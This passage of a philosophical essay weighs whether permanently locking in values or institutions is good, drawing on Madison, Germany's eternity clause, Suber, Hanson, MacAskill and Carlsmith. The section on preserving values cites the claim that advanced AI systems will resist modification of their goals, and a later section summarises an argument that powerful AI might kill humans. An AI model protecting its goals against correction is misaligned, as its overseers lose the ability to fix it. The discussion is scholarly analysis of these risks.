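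*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests the claim to self-rule with a less comfortable example, in which our descendants decide that the best life is one spent in a digital pod with an AI companion. If we prevented this because it repels us, we would be making their choice for them, and the essay argues that even a well-meant lock-in does the same. It recommends that we act like gardeners, who tend the soil without knowing what will bloom, rather than architects. But if we had designed our descendants to want the pods, we couldn't defend the pods by appealing to their choice.

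Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, directs a similar complaint at longtermists, including those who want to prevent lock-in. He argues that MacAskill and the movement he leads presume to act partly as humanity's legislators without consent from the living or the unborn. If consent is what matters, people need it to keep the future open as well as to close it.

### What freedom and democracy imply for lasting institutions

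The claim to self-rule raises the question of who should take part in a decision that lasts for millions of years. Schmidt and Barrett describe two popular answers: everybody whose interests the decision affects, or everybody who must obey it. People born after a lock-in seem to qualify under both, although the non-identity problem casts doubt on whether the lock-in affects their interests. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate of 10,000 future people for every person now alive, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. If all of them could vote on a permanent constitution, the living would have about 0.01% of the votes.

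Future people can't vote today, but a constitution that people can repeal lets each generation vote in its turn. Democracy therefore provides an objection to lock-in that doesn't depend on how later generations would vote.

The objection may have limited weight, however. Schmidt and Barrett discuss John Halstead's argument that almost every major theory of democracy allows results to outweigh fair procedure when the stakes are high enough. Few decisions have higher stakes than a permanent one, so Halstead's argument implies that the loss of self-rule should not block a lock-in that would prevent enormous harm. But Schmidt and Barrett warn that people who care about the long term should be very wary of a government that declares a perpetual emergency, because it could lock in bad values or totalitarian rule.

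Schmidt and Barrett also distinguish between promoting freedom and respecting it. Someone who wants to maximize freedom over all of history might restrict one generation to protect the next 20 million, while someone who thinks freedom sets limits on how we may treat people can't simply add it up this way. But they point out that even libertarians often allow interference with one person to prevent interference with another, and might also want later people to have libertarian institutions. Neither approach makes every lock-in wrong, since permanent laws against slavery would restrict would-be slaveholders and protect everybody else.

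Schmidt and Barrett add that free societies are less likely to lock in contested values. That is a practical reason for freedom, but it doesn't help us decide between Open and Closed, because neither world has any mistakes left to correct.

### Diversity and novelty

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (February 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that a variety of moral outlooks is good in itself. He asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He expects most people to prefer life to bare rock, to prefer reefs and rainforests to nothing but microbes, and to want some creatures that can make art and wonder about the stars. He then asks whether we would want those creatures to all share the same values. He hopes they would disagree, form rival projects and explore many ways of living, though not to the point of genocide.

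Schwitzgebel admits that he has described this vividly but not argued for it. He does give two reasons for treating moral diversity like other kinds of diversity. First, ethics is full of dilemmas with no single best answer. Second, people's moral values are hard to separate from the rest of their lives, so a farmer and a civil rights lawyer will naturally care about different things. He also denies that diversity matters only because it is beautiful, since beauty depends on at least an imagined spectator.

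A reader objected in the comments that some moral questions may have right answers. If pulling the lever in a trolley problem is wrong, it seems odd to hope that some people will pull it for the sake of variety. Schwitzgebel's first reason covers questions with several acceptable answers. He wants diversity only within reasonable limits, so his view gives no reason to regret a lock-in that excludes only unreasonable values. The planet example may also mislead us, because a varied planet sounds happier and more interesting than a uniform one, and that impression is hard to set aside.

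Using diversity as an argument against lock-in has another problem. Open and Closed contain the same cultures, religions and inventions, so they are equally diverse. Open could have become more diverse, but it didn't, and it could equally have become less diverse. The same is true of novelty, since a world where something new happens every day is no less novel if machines in a bunker would have prevented some other new thing.

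Diversity therefore counts against lock-ins that make the world more uniform. If one creed became permanent, all the others would disappear, and on Schwitzgebel's view this could be a loss even if everybody was content. But his view doesn't explain what is wrong with a lock-in that preserves many ways of life. If a thousand cultures would otherwise merge into one, machines that protected all of them would keep the world more diverse by closing off some futures.

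### The case that nothing is lost

Some people will say that Closed is just as good, because only wellbeing matters and the same people have the same experiences in both worlds. Sen notes that standard economics takes a similar view, on which consumers would be just as well off if they lost every option except the one they would choose.

This argument depends on the assumption that people in Open and Closed have equally good lives. Sen thinks choosing may itself be part of living well, and if so, people in Closed could have worse lives without feeling any different. Comparing the two worlds can't settle this, because we have to decide what makes a life go well before we can say that the lives in them are equally good. Still, it is consistent to think that only experiences matter, and people who think so have no reason to prefer Open.

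Another argument against the view that closing the future is bad in itself is that every choice closes some possibilities. A society that makes one yes-or-no decision a year has 1,024 possible histories over ten years. After the first decision 512 remain, and after the tenth only one does. The number falls however wisely the society decides, and refusing to decide would close possibilities too. If the loss of possible futures were bad in itself, every marriage, treaty and new road would be slightly bad for that reason alone.

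That conclusion isn't absurd, since something can be common and still be bad, but it suggests that critics of lock-in should object to something more specific. Open also loses possible histories every year, but each new generation there has the power to decide about its constitution, while in Closed no generation after the founders ever does. A critic can regret the permanent loss of that power without regretting every choice anyone makes.

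Open and Closed differ even if determinism is true, that is, even if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Determinism may seem to imply that Open was never really open, because neither world ever had more than one possible future. But a vote to repeal the constitution would have ended it in Open and not in Closed, and this can be true even if the past ensured that nobody would vote that way.

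A comparison with friendship makes it more plausible that what some machines would have done can affect how good a world is. Suppose you have a friend who would have abandoned you if you had become ill, but you stayed healthy and never found out. Many people would rather have had a loyal friend, even though their lives would have felt the same. They care about what a friend would have done, so they can't dismiss the difference between Open and Closed merely because nobody tested the machines. But they may care because a disloyal friend has a bad attitude towards them, and the founders of Closed may have had a bad attitude towards their descendants. If that is what bothers us, our objection is to how the founders treated their descendants, and it would not apply to a future that closed by accident.

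### Closure that nobody imposes

Two hypothetical cases help separate these objections. In the first, a civilisation never wants to leave its solar system, and debris from a natural collision would destroy any ship that tried. In the second, a society's members live indefinitely, no new people are ever born, and the members unanimously adopt a constitution that they can never repeal. The table compares both with the usual case, in which one generation binds those that follow.

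| What might be bad about the closure | A natural accident closes the future | People bind only themselves | One generation binds the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents would prevent people from acting | No | Yes, if the enforcers would stop them | Yes |
| People have fewer real alternatives to choose from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can't make their own laws | No | No, because they made this one | Yes |
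| Somebody has uncontrolled power over them | No | Yes, if the enforcers answer to nobody | Yes |
| The world becomes less diverse | Only if it becomes more uniform | Only if it becomes more uniform | Only if it becomes more uniform |

Only the objection about real alternatives applies to every lock-in, and it is also the one that Gustafsson's paradox threatens. Carter's version of it is narrower if freedom means the absence of obstacles that other people create, as liberals usually understand it, because it then doesn't apply to a future closed by debris. The objections from self-rule and domination depend on how people treat one another, so they count against permanent rule by a government but not against a future that nature has closed. They also avoid the paradox, since they don't require choice itself to be good.

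The case of people who bind only themselves is less clear than the table suggests. Someone who lived for a million years might share no memories, friends or values with the person they were when they voted for the constitution. They would be the same person in name, but they could complain about the vote much as a descendant could. Over such long periods, there may be little difference between binding oneself and binding somebody else.

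## Whether fixing something for good can be good

People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, under orders to ignore him if he begs to be let go. Giving up an option because you expect to misuse it, as Ulysses does, is called precommitment. It is a simple case in which closing off part of the future does good.

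### Binding oneself and binding others

In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), the social theorist Jon Elster lists what people may want to protect themselves against: passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency. Someone is time-inconsistent if, for example, they would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30, but will take the £100 on day 30. They can protect themselves by removing the tempting option, making it more expensive, delaying it, or avoiding learning that it exists.

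Ulysses needed to be tied to the mast only until his ship had passed the Sirens, and he would have died there if nobody had ever untied him. Precommitment justifies a restraint only while the temptation lasts, so it can justify a permanent restraint only if the temptation is permanent. Some temptations may be permanent, such as the temptation for majorities to persecute people they dislike.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story this is easy because everyone knows beforehand what the song does to people. In politics, the people giving the original orders may not be thinking clearly. In 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to keep the country together, and could have compared themselves to Ulysses.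 Too few states ratified it, and the Civil War made it irrelevant.

Spinoza used the story of Ulysses to defend laws that even a king can't repeal. In a passage quoted in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza describes such laws as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers obey the king when they refuse an order that breaks them. He adds that Ulysses thanked his men afterwards. Those thanks are good evidence that the men were right, because by then Ulysses could no longer hear the song and was free to complain. People under a permanent constitution may approve of it, but they can never look back on it after being released from it, as Ulysses could.

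Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, describes changing his mind about whether constitutions are like the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. Even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. The comparison fits lock-in less well over time, because the founders bind themselves for a few decades, but every later generation must live under constraints it did not choose.

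### Madison's defence of inherited law

Binding other people needs a different justification. Madison offered one in February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply to Jefferson's argument that every law should expire after 19 years. He divided the acts of a society into three classes: its constitution; laws that the legislature can't revoke at will, such as those that promise to repay a debt; and ordinary laws.

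His objections about constitutions are practical. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought helpful to even the most rational government. Each revision might create factions that would not otherwise exist. If people failed to agree on a new constitution before the old one expired, they might have no government.

Madison thought that debts could bind later generations as a matter of justice. The living own the earth in its natural state, but the dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements take on the obligations that come with them. A nation may also borrow to repel an invader whose conquest would have harmed people for many generations, and repaying the loan might take more than 19 years. Madison's condition is that later generations must not owe more than they received.

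If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them. Madison expected violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property and people who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people would have less reason to work for distant rewards.

He saw no way to avoid these problems except to accept that people consent to an established law if they don't object to it. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would fail, because everyone who came of age would first have to agree that the majority could bind them, and anyone who refused would be outside the law.

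All this supports laws that last a long time by default, which are different from laws that nobody can change. Debts also end, because a nation eventually pays them off. Under Paine's condition, silence counts as consent only where people can repeal the law. Madison admitted that relying on silence has its dangers, but thought that good constitutional design could reduce them. His condition for debts suggests that a permanent rule might be fair if later generations gain more from it than they lose. A ban on slavery might meet that condition, while compulsory worship probably would not. Madison also hoped that Jefferson's principle would discourage the living from imposing unjust burdens on their successors.

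### Germany's eternity clause

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, tries to make some principles permanent. According to the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's English version, *Basic Law*, most amendments require two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Under Article 79(3), no majority may amend away the principles in Article 1, which protects human dignity, or Article 20, which covers democracy and the rule of law. The article also protects the division of the country into states and the states' basic role in making laws.

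The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) describes this "eternity clause" as a response to past experience of liberal democracy slowly eroding or suddenly collapsing. In March 1933, the Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament. The vote met the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, after the government had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. A clause like Article 79(3) would have made it harder for judges and civil servants to tell themselves that the new regime was legal, though it would not have stopped the stormtroopers outside.

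"Eternity" is an exaggeration, however, because under Article 146 the Basic Law ends when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. The judges left open whether a new constitution would have to respect the same principles. The clause also depends on people to follow it, and they can ignore it. It turned 77 in May 2026, and 77 years is too short to tell whether an institution is permanent or will be gone within a millennium. The clause is an example of entrenchment, which makes some rules harder to change than others, but there is little evidence so far that it is lock-in.

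The clause leaves much of the Basic Law open to change. According to *Does Germany's Basic Law need an update?* (2026), Germans have amended the rest of it about 70 times since 1949, including a change that lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The case for permanence is also stronger for some of the principles the clause protects than for others. It is hard to imagine a good reason for a state to abandon respect for human dignity. But the clause also protects federalism, and later Germans might reasonably prefer to be governed without it, as France is, while remaining a democracy.

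### Rights and weapons

Besides basic human rights, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a ban on weapons that could cause civilisation to collapse might be worth making permanent, since many groups with different values could agree that such weapons should never be used.

The case for permanence is stronger for the weapons ban. If a country abolishes religious freedom and restores it fifty years later, those who suffered can't get their years back, but their descendants can still have good lives, whereas a single lapse in the weapons ban might leave no descendants. If an ordinary ban lapses once every thousand years on average, and each lapse carries a one in ten chance that somebody destroys civilisation before governments restore the ban, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. Civilisation then has about a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. A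 ban that never lapsed would remove this risk.

A permanent ban could also turn out to be a mistake if people one day need nuclear explosives, perhaps to deflect an asteroid. But Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural disasters at 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundredth of the risk from lapses in this example. Even a ban that left people helpless against every natural disaster would make them safer. Enforcing the ban could be more dangerous, because whoever has enough power to stop everyone from building a weapon may use that power for other purposes.

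Rights raise a different problem because people keep changing their minds about what counts as a right. Someone who listed basic rights in 1750 would probably have left out a woman's right to vote. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making institutions stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A permanent ban on cruel punishment, for example, could leave each generation to decide what is cruel. People could then extend the right as they learned more, but they could also weaken it by deciding that very little is cruel.

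### Why almost anyone would want to preserve their values

The arguments so far for fixing something have depended on what it is, but another seems to work for any values. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will try to protect their goals from modification unless their designers prevent it. Nick Bostrom later argued similarly that most agents of any kind, whatever they ultimately want, have reason to keep wanting it, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they continue to pursue it.

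An agent that keeps its current values will bring about the best outcome it can reach, as judged by those values. If it adopts new values, it will bring about the outcome that is best by the new ones, which is often worse by the old ones and never better. This is true whatever the agent values, whether happiness, obedience to God or the number of paperclips.

In his essay for Forethought on persistent path dependence, MacAskill applies the same reasoning to politics. He says that failing to lock in your values "might seem morally reckless", because fascists might eventually take over, but that a fascist would have the same worry about liberal democracy. Suppose each rates a future under their own values at 100 and one under the other's at 0, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that their descendants will change sides. Each will then expect locking in their own values to make the future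 better by 20 points.

They can't both be right, so the argument can't show that lock-in is good. It does help explain why people attempt lock-in. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people. The sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In the 1970s the Khmer Rouge abolished religion. The crusaders and the Khmer Rouge had very different values but the same reason to eliminate their rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that a libertarian group might want permanent protection for individual freedom, and that a very rich society could make its institutions more stable without giving up much else.

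An observer who learns only that a group wants to lock in its values therefore learns little about whether those values are good. Suppose 30% of powerful groups have good values. If good and bad groups are equally likely to attempt lock-in, 30% of those who attempt it will have good values. But people with good values may be more willing to reconsider them. If 40% of the good groups and 80% of the bad ones attempt lock-in, only about 18% of the attempts will come from good groups. MacAskill gives some reason to expect such a difference, since he thinks people who seek power ruthlessly enough to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths.

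A liberal might answer that liberal values really are better than fascist ones. That is a good reason to prefer a liberal lock-in to a fascist one, but it comes from an argument for liberalism, not from the liberal's wish to remain liberal. People whose values have changed are usually glad of it, because they judge the change by their new values. This is true even of liberals who become fascists, so approval afterwards is no better as evidence than the wish to keep one's current values.

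The argument has exceptions. Elster observes that people may commit themselves to anger to get their way, so someone could gain from acquiring a fierce temper. A more important exception, though perhaps only an apparent one, is a person who wants to do whatever is right and thinks they may be wrong about what that is. By their own standards, making their current opinions permanent would be a mistake, but they would still have reason to preserve their concern with doing what is right and their ability to find out what that is. *AGI and Lock-in* describes groups like this, which might let later people decide what the future should be like but try to secure good conditions for them to deliberate in.

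Even that choice isn't neutral. The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* points out that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones, which future generations may regret. Its author still thinks respecting those generations' autonomy is most prudent.

### Would change destroy everything of value?

Preserving one's values seems much more urgent to someone who expects any change to be a disaster. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) criticises an argument that leads to this expectation, though he does not discuss lock-in by name. His essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

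In Hanson's summary, the book argues that you can't predict what a mind will want in new circumstances from the process that shaped it. Nobody would have guessed from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. In the same way, we can't predict what today's AI systems will want once they are much more powerful, and most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. Joyful minds are also rare among possible minds, so a future that belonged to these systems would contain little of value.

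Hanson objects that this argument applies equally to our human descendants, whom evolution and culture will also shape in circumstances we can't foresee. If unpredictable change is enough to make AI worthless and murderous, it should do the same to them. If we divide all future people into a small group that we identify with and a much larger group of others, the same reasoning implies that the large group will one day want things we can't predict and will kill the small one, so we ought to prevent the large group from ever existing. Hanson expects readers to find this conclusion absurd.

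Some people have told Hanson that AI is different because it changes faster, or because human desires are less flexible. He replies that culture can also change values quickly and makes humans very flexible. He doubts that joy is rare, and he doubts that the way a mind was shaped tells us nothing about what it will want. He also doubts that all our influence must come early, because people could have a long period in which to respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like.

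The objection works well against anyone who thinks that change is bad in itself. Suppose each generation shares 99% of its parents' values. After a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, people share only about 37% of the original values. The first generation would be horrified and wish it had fixed its values, but the hundredth would be equally horrified by the first, and any generation in between could make the same case for fixing its own. People who are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix their values permanently have some reason to hesitate before trying to fix theirs.

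Hanson's argument is less reassuring about any particular change. Human descendants will inherit brains much like ours, whereas AI systems might not resemble us at all, so someone could consistently fear AI and welcome cultural change. In the comments on the essay, Falk Lieder argues that a taste for ice cream was predictable, since evolution gave us only rough ways to detect useful food. Erich Grunewald replies that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in the same way. Grunewald's examples partly support Hanson, because they are unpredictable changes that most people are glad about, but they don't show that the next such change will be equally welcome.

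### Security and permanence

Permanence might also be good in itself, apart from what it protects. Two imaginary villages, Hearth and Barn, help to test this. In Hearth, every household takes in travellers caught in a storm and feeds them at the family table. Any household could stop, but none ever will. In Barn, machines make every household offer travellers a dry barn and some bread. The machines will enforce this rule for ever, and nobody can replace it with a worse or better one.

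In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that some goods depend on what would happen in other circumstances as well as on what actually happens. A friend helps you now and would also help you if it became inconvenient. Freedom from domination requires protection that would still work if other people turned against you.

Security across possibilities is different from security over time, so this does not support permanence. Suppose the people of Hearth would turn travellers away in a famine, but no famine ever comes. Their hospitality lasts for ever, yet travellers there are never secure, because their welcome depends on good harvests. Suppose a third village passes a law requiring hospitality for one summer, and the courts would enforce the law even if every householder objected. Travellers that summer are secure in Pettit's sense, although the law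 expires in September.

If the people of Hearth are so kind that they would share their last loaf, travellers are much safer. But they still depend on their hosts' goodwill, and Pettit would want them to have legal protection as well. Barn provides it, so a traveller there doesn't have to flatter anyone for a place to sleep. That is worth something in addition to the warmth and the bread. The same consideration favours Closed, whose machines would have protected religious minorities if the majority had ever become hostile.

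But this value depends on what the machines protect. Slaves are worse off if the law secures their owners' power against every change of heart, so making a bad practice more secure makes it worse. In Barn, the machines guarantee travellers at least bread but also prevent them from ever getting soup. The machines are also a problem on Pettit's view, because he holds that a government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it, and nobody in Barn controls the machines. A law that courts enforced and villagers could amend, slowly and after long debate, would give travellers most of the same security without this problem. It would protect them less well against a majority that stayed hostile long enough to change it, and how much that matters depends on how likely such a majority is.

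### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who loves an old building values that particular building, and wouldn't want it torn down just because an architect could design a slightly more beautiful one. Cohen didn't think this argument gave us reason to preserve injustice, and he accepted that a large enough improvement could justify losing something valuable.

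His view gives the people of Hearth a reason to keep their custom even if someone invents a slightly better way to look after travellers. They can act on this reason without any machines, and they do, because they value the custom. His view gives less support to Barn's rule. The rule has some value, so the villagers might reasonably hesitate to replace it, but the machines would reject every alternative, however good.

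Suppose people count an existing practice as worth 10% more than an equally good new one. If the practice is worth 100, they will replace it only with something worth more than 110. If the best alternative starts at 100 and improves by 1% each generation, they will switch in the tenth generation. This kind of conservatism delays change until the gain is large enough. In Barn, by contrast, travellers would still be eating bread in the barn after seventy generations, when the alternative could be worth twice as much, and after 232, when it could be worth ten times as much.

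Cohen's argument also applies to things that don't exist yet. If later villagers start a music festival or build a library, they will have the same kind of reason to keep it. Founders who fix their own favourite practices for ever may prevent such things from being created, or leave later people no way to save them.

A practice can also seem better for being permanent because it lasts longer. If Hearth shelters ten travellers a year, it shelters ten million in a million years. That is a very good reason to want the custom to continue, but all of the extra value comes from the travellers. To find out whether permanence itself adds anything, we have to compare practices that last equally long. Suppose machines had enforced Hearth's custom in a neighbouring village, and a comet destroyed both villages after a million years. The neighbours' travellers would have been more secure and their householders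 less free, but the travellers would have had no more dinners than Hearth's. It is hard to see what else they would have gained from the fact that, without the comet, the machines would have gone on for ever.

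## Whether preventing lock-in requires lock-in

Anyone who wants to keep the future open has to stop other people from closing it for as long as someone might try. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox". In a passage quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that society needs to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He thinks that if nobody interfered, the ideologies with the strongest armies and the greatest will to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others. His suggestions include protecting free speech and setting international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

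Locking in one thing to keep others open isn't a contradiction. A debating club can have an unbreakable rule that every member gets to speak without settling what the members will conclude. Similarly, a permanent guarantee of free speech fixes an institution so that values can keep changing.

If people can change the rule that protects all their other choices, somebody may one day abolish it and close off those choices. But making the rule unchangeable would itself be a lock-in.

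### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

A version of this problem arises in constitutional law. A constitution's amendment clause sets out how people may change the constitution, but it is unclear whether they can use the clause to change the clause itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that they can't without contradicting themselves. Suber's *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) is a book-length study of the puzzle.

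Suppose that under the old clause an amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it. The states want a new clause, under which an amendment is valid if and only if voters approve it in a referendum. Following the chapter *Self-Application*, we can set out Ross's problem like this:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified the new clause.
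3. Therefore the new clause is valid, which means that an amendment is valid if and only if voters approve it in a referendum.

The conclusion and the first premise give different tests for the same thing, so they contradict each other. This can't happen in a valid argument with consistent premises. Suber doesn't think we can remove the contradiction by saying that the clauses apply at different times, the old one until Tuesday and the new one from Wednesday. He argues that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the old one has to stay among the premises.

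Ross's own solution was to suppose that an unwritten rule stands above every amendment clause. It requires people to obey the authority that the clause sets up "until this authority itself points out a successor", then obey the successor, and so on. Nobody can change this higher rule, because that would require another rule above it.

In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber calls this solution comical, since logicians' need for such a rule is no evidence that any legal system has one. He also points out that 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses and that no court had ever struck down a change for this reason. He thinks a law's authority comes ultimately from its acceptance by officials and the public. The parties to a contract can likewise drop a clause that forbids changes, because their agreement gave the contract its force.

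Suber has the better account of the legal systems we know, but engineers could give machines the rule that Ross imagined: obey the present constitution until it names a successor, then obey the successor. These machines would let people change every law, including the law about changing laws. However, if a legislature followed the correct procedure to appoint a dictator, and the dictator decreed that there would be no more successors, the machines would obey that decree and protect the tyranny for ever.

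The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can do anything, including permanently give its power away, while one with "continuing" power can do anything except that. As Suber notes, John Stuart Mill treated personal freedom as continuing when he denied that it includes the freedom to give it up.

Applying the distinction to a constitution shows the lock-in paradox most plainly. A people with self-embracing power are free to lock themselves in, while a people with continuing power are already locked in on one point, because they can never abolish the next vote. Continuing power puts far less at stake, however, since they can still vote for anything else.

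### Choosing the exceptions

*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that can be altered only by a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This idea comes close to continuing power. According to the paper, building such an institution might require some of the same methods as locking in a specific set of values, and its designers would have to leave out anything that prevented progress.

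The word "endorsed" leaves open who must do the endorsing, and the two examples can conflict. Suppose 70% of voters want to make everyone worship one god, but a council that has spent decades on moral questions can find no good argument for it. If the vote prevails, the council is only advisory. If the council prevails, whoever appoints its members has great power over the future. If both must agree, change becomes rarer, which favours the original constitution. The founders' choice between these arrangements could shape people's values for thousands of years, even if the founders never specified any values.

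People trying to prevent lock-in might not notice that they are favouring their own side. Schliesser quotes MacAskill's view that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". MacAskill thinks it would be better still to remove the risk of lock-in and let everyone see that it is gone, because then nobody would need to race to lock in their values first. Schliesser replies that taking moral disagreement seriously also means tolerating people who are closed-minded or who dislike moral risks. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who holds that our basic interest is in not being forced to pursue ends we find repugnant, rather than in being able to choose our ends.

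A community that regards its scripture as settled would not see a constitution devoted to moral exploration as neutral. It might ask for a right to be left alone, which the founders could add to the constitution. The drawback is that the community could then raise children who never heard of any other way to live.

No list of exceptions can be neutral, because people who want a single faith enforced forever will lose under every list. If the founders let later generations revise the list by vote, voters can remove first reflection and then voting from it. The founders could add higher rules that limit revision, but they have to stop at some point, and the highest rule is then locked in.

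They may also have moral reasons to want something fixed there. A future open to every change is open to slavery and torture. Someone whose main concern is to prevent extreme suffering could reasonably want a ban on torture that no vote can remove. That person would then have to explain why this conviction deserves permanent protection when other people's convictions don't.

### What happens with no safeguard

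A society could instead make nothing permanent, but it could still become locked in without anyone wanting it. Because a permanent state cannot be undone, even a small yearly risk of entering one accumulates. In the earlier example, where the risk is 0.1% each year, the society's chance of still being open is 37% after 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

These figures might apply much sooner. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that wars and shifts of power come largely from social and technological change, which could speed up if machines think faster than people. If the yearly risk rose tenfold as a result, the chance that the future is still open would fall to 37% within a century.

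For openness to last, something lasting has to bring the rate of lock-in close to zero and keep it there. It might be someone or something that guards against lock-in, or it might be a fact about the world, such as if no group could ever conquer another across the distances between stars. But a fact like that would also make the borders between groups permanent, which is itself a form of lock-in.

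A society needs a safeguard against lock-in only if somebody can make something permanent. In that case, the same methods should be available for protecting openness, so the paradox arises only where people have the means to respond to it.

### When the fittest values win

The future could also close without anyone seizing power. Suppose two groups have different values, and one group's population grows 0.01 percentage points a year faster than the other's, a difference nobody would notice within a lifetime. If the faster-growing group starts with 1% of the total population, it will have half after about 46,000 years and 99% after another 46,000.

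In a 2004 paper, Bostrom warned that future human evolution might favour beings that are intelligent and productive but have lost everything we care about, perhaps including consciousness. He argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, by changing which traits help beings multiply.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, asks when this is a real danger. He sets aside whether people can compete as workers. He is confident that in the long run they can't, but their values could still guide the machines that do the work. He also sets aside contests that leave everybody worse off, such as arms races, because all sides have a reason to agree to stop.

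The harder problem arises when good values are themselves a handicap. Normally they needn't be, because someone who wants to fill space with happy people can gather resources as ruthlessly as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips, and then use them differently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith thinks it may fail against "locusts", his term for beings that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would refuse to do that. They also couldn't bargain with the locust, because it wants to burn galaxies.

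Good values might also be a handicap in more familiar ways. People who won't lie or steal have fewer strategies to choose from, those who must protect frail human bodies have a weak point to defend, and stopping to think may mean losing to rivals who act at once. Carlsmith also warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal democracies, since they have succeeded for only a century or so, against a very small sample of the political arrangements that might one day compete.

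The obvious remedy is to forbid anyone to create locusts, or to limit space settlement, population growth or military power. Carlsmith finds such restrictions frightening and compares them to the actions of Cronus, who in myth ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restriction.

He isn't certain that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if every intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, goes further, arguing that human values are not arbitrary and that they came out of fierce competition. That is a good reason to doubt that competition always destroys what we value. But our ancestors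 competed as small groups of animals that had to raise children together, and machines that can copy themselves would not be under the same pressures.

Competition between values may also never produce a permanent winner. Carlsmith remarks that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If A's values defeat B's, B's defeat C's and C's defeat A's, the three might take turns being ahead forever, and an observer could not predict which would lead in a million years.

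Moral argument might push the other way. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that moral progress isn't a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he called it "a weak force". A weak force can still be enough over a long time. Suppose that at each step a society's values have a 51% chance of getting better and a 49% chance of getting worse by the same amount. After 100 steps, chance matters far more than the tendency to improve, but after 10,000 there is about a 98% chance that values are better than they were at the start. If competition pushed in the opposite direction slightly harder than argument did, the odds would be reversed. This is the best argument for some protection from competition during a period meant for thinking, like the long reflection.

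### Hanson's warning about central power

Hanson accepts that competition may eventually make everyone's values alike, but he guesses that this will happen much faster if people give some central body, or a worldwide mob, the power to regulate competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he complains that MacAskill never considers this danger in his own proposals. A body strong enough to impose a long reflection, or to stop large nations from growing, could also take over. Hanson suspects that many people favour such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

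*AGI and Lock-in* gives his worry some support, though it doesn't discuss him on this point. It suggests that decision-makers may have to invest heavily in stability just to keep their power and stay safe during their own lifetimes. They might set up central enforcement of treaties, or reorganise governments so that someone can continually check essential AI systems. The paper adds that after this investment, making the arrangement last far longer might take little extra effort. An institution set up to keep the future open could therefore need little further work to become one that closes it.

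Suppose again that an unguarded society has a 0.1% chance of closing each year, and that a guard would cut this to 0.01%. Suppose also that there is a chance *q* that the guard takes over as soon as it has the power. The guard then makes the society more likely to stay open over the next century only if *q* is below about 9%, and over the next thousand years only if *q* is below about 59%.

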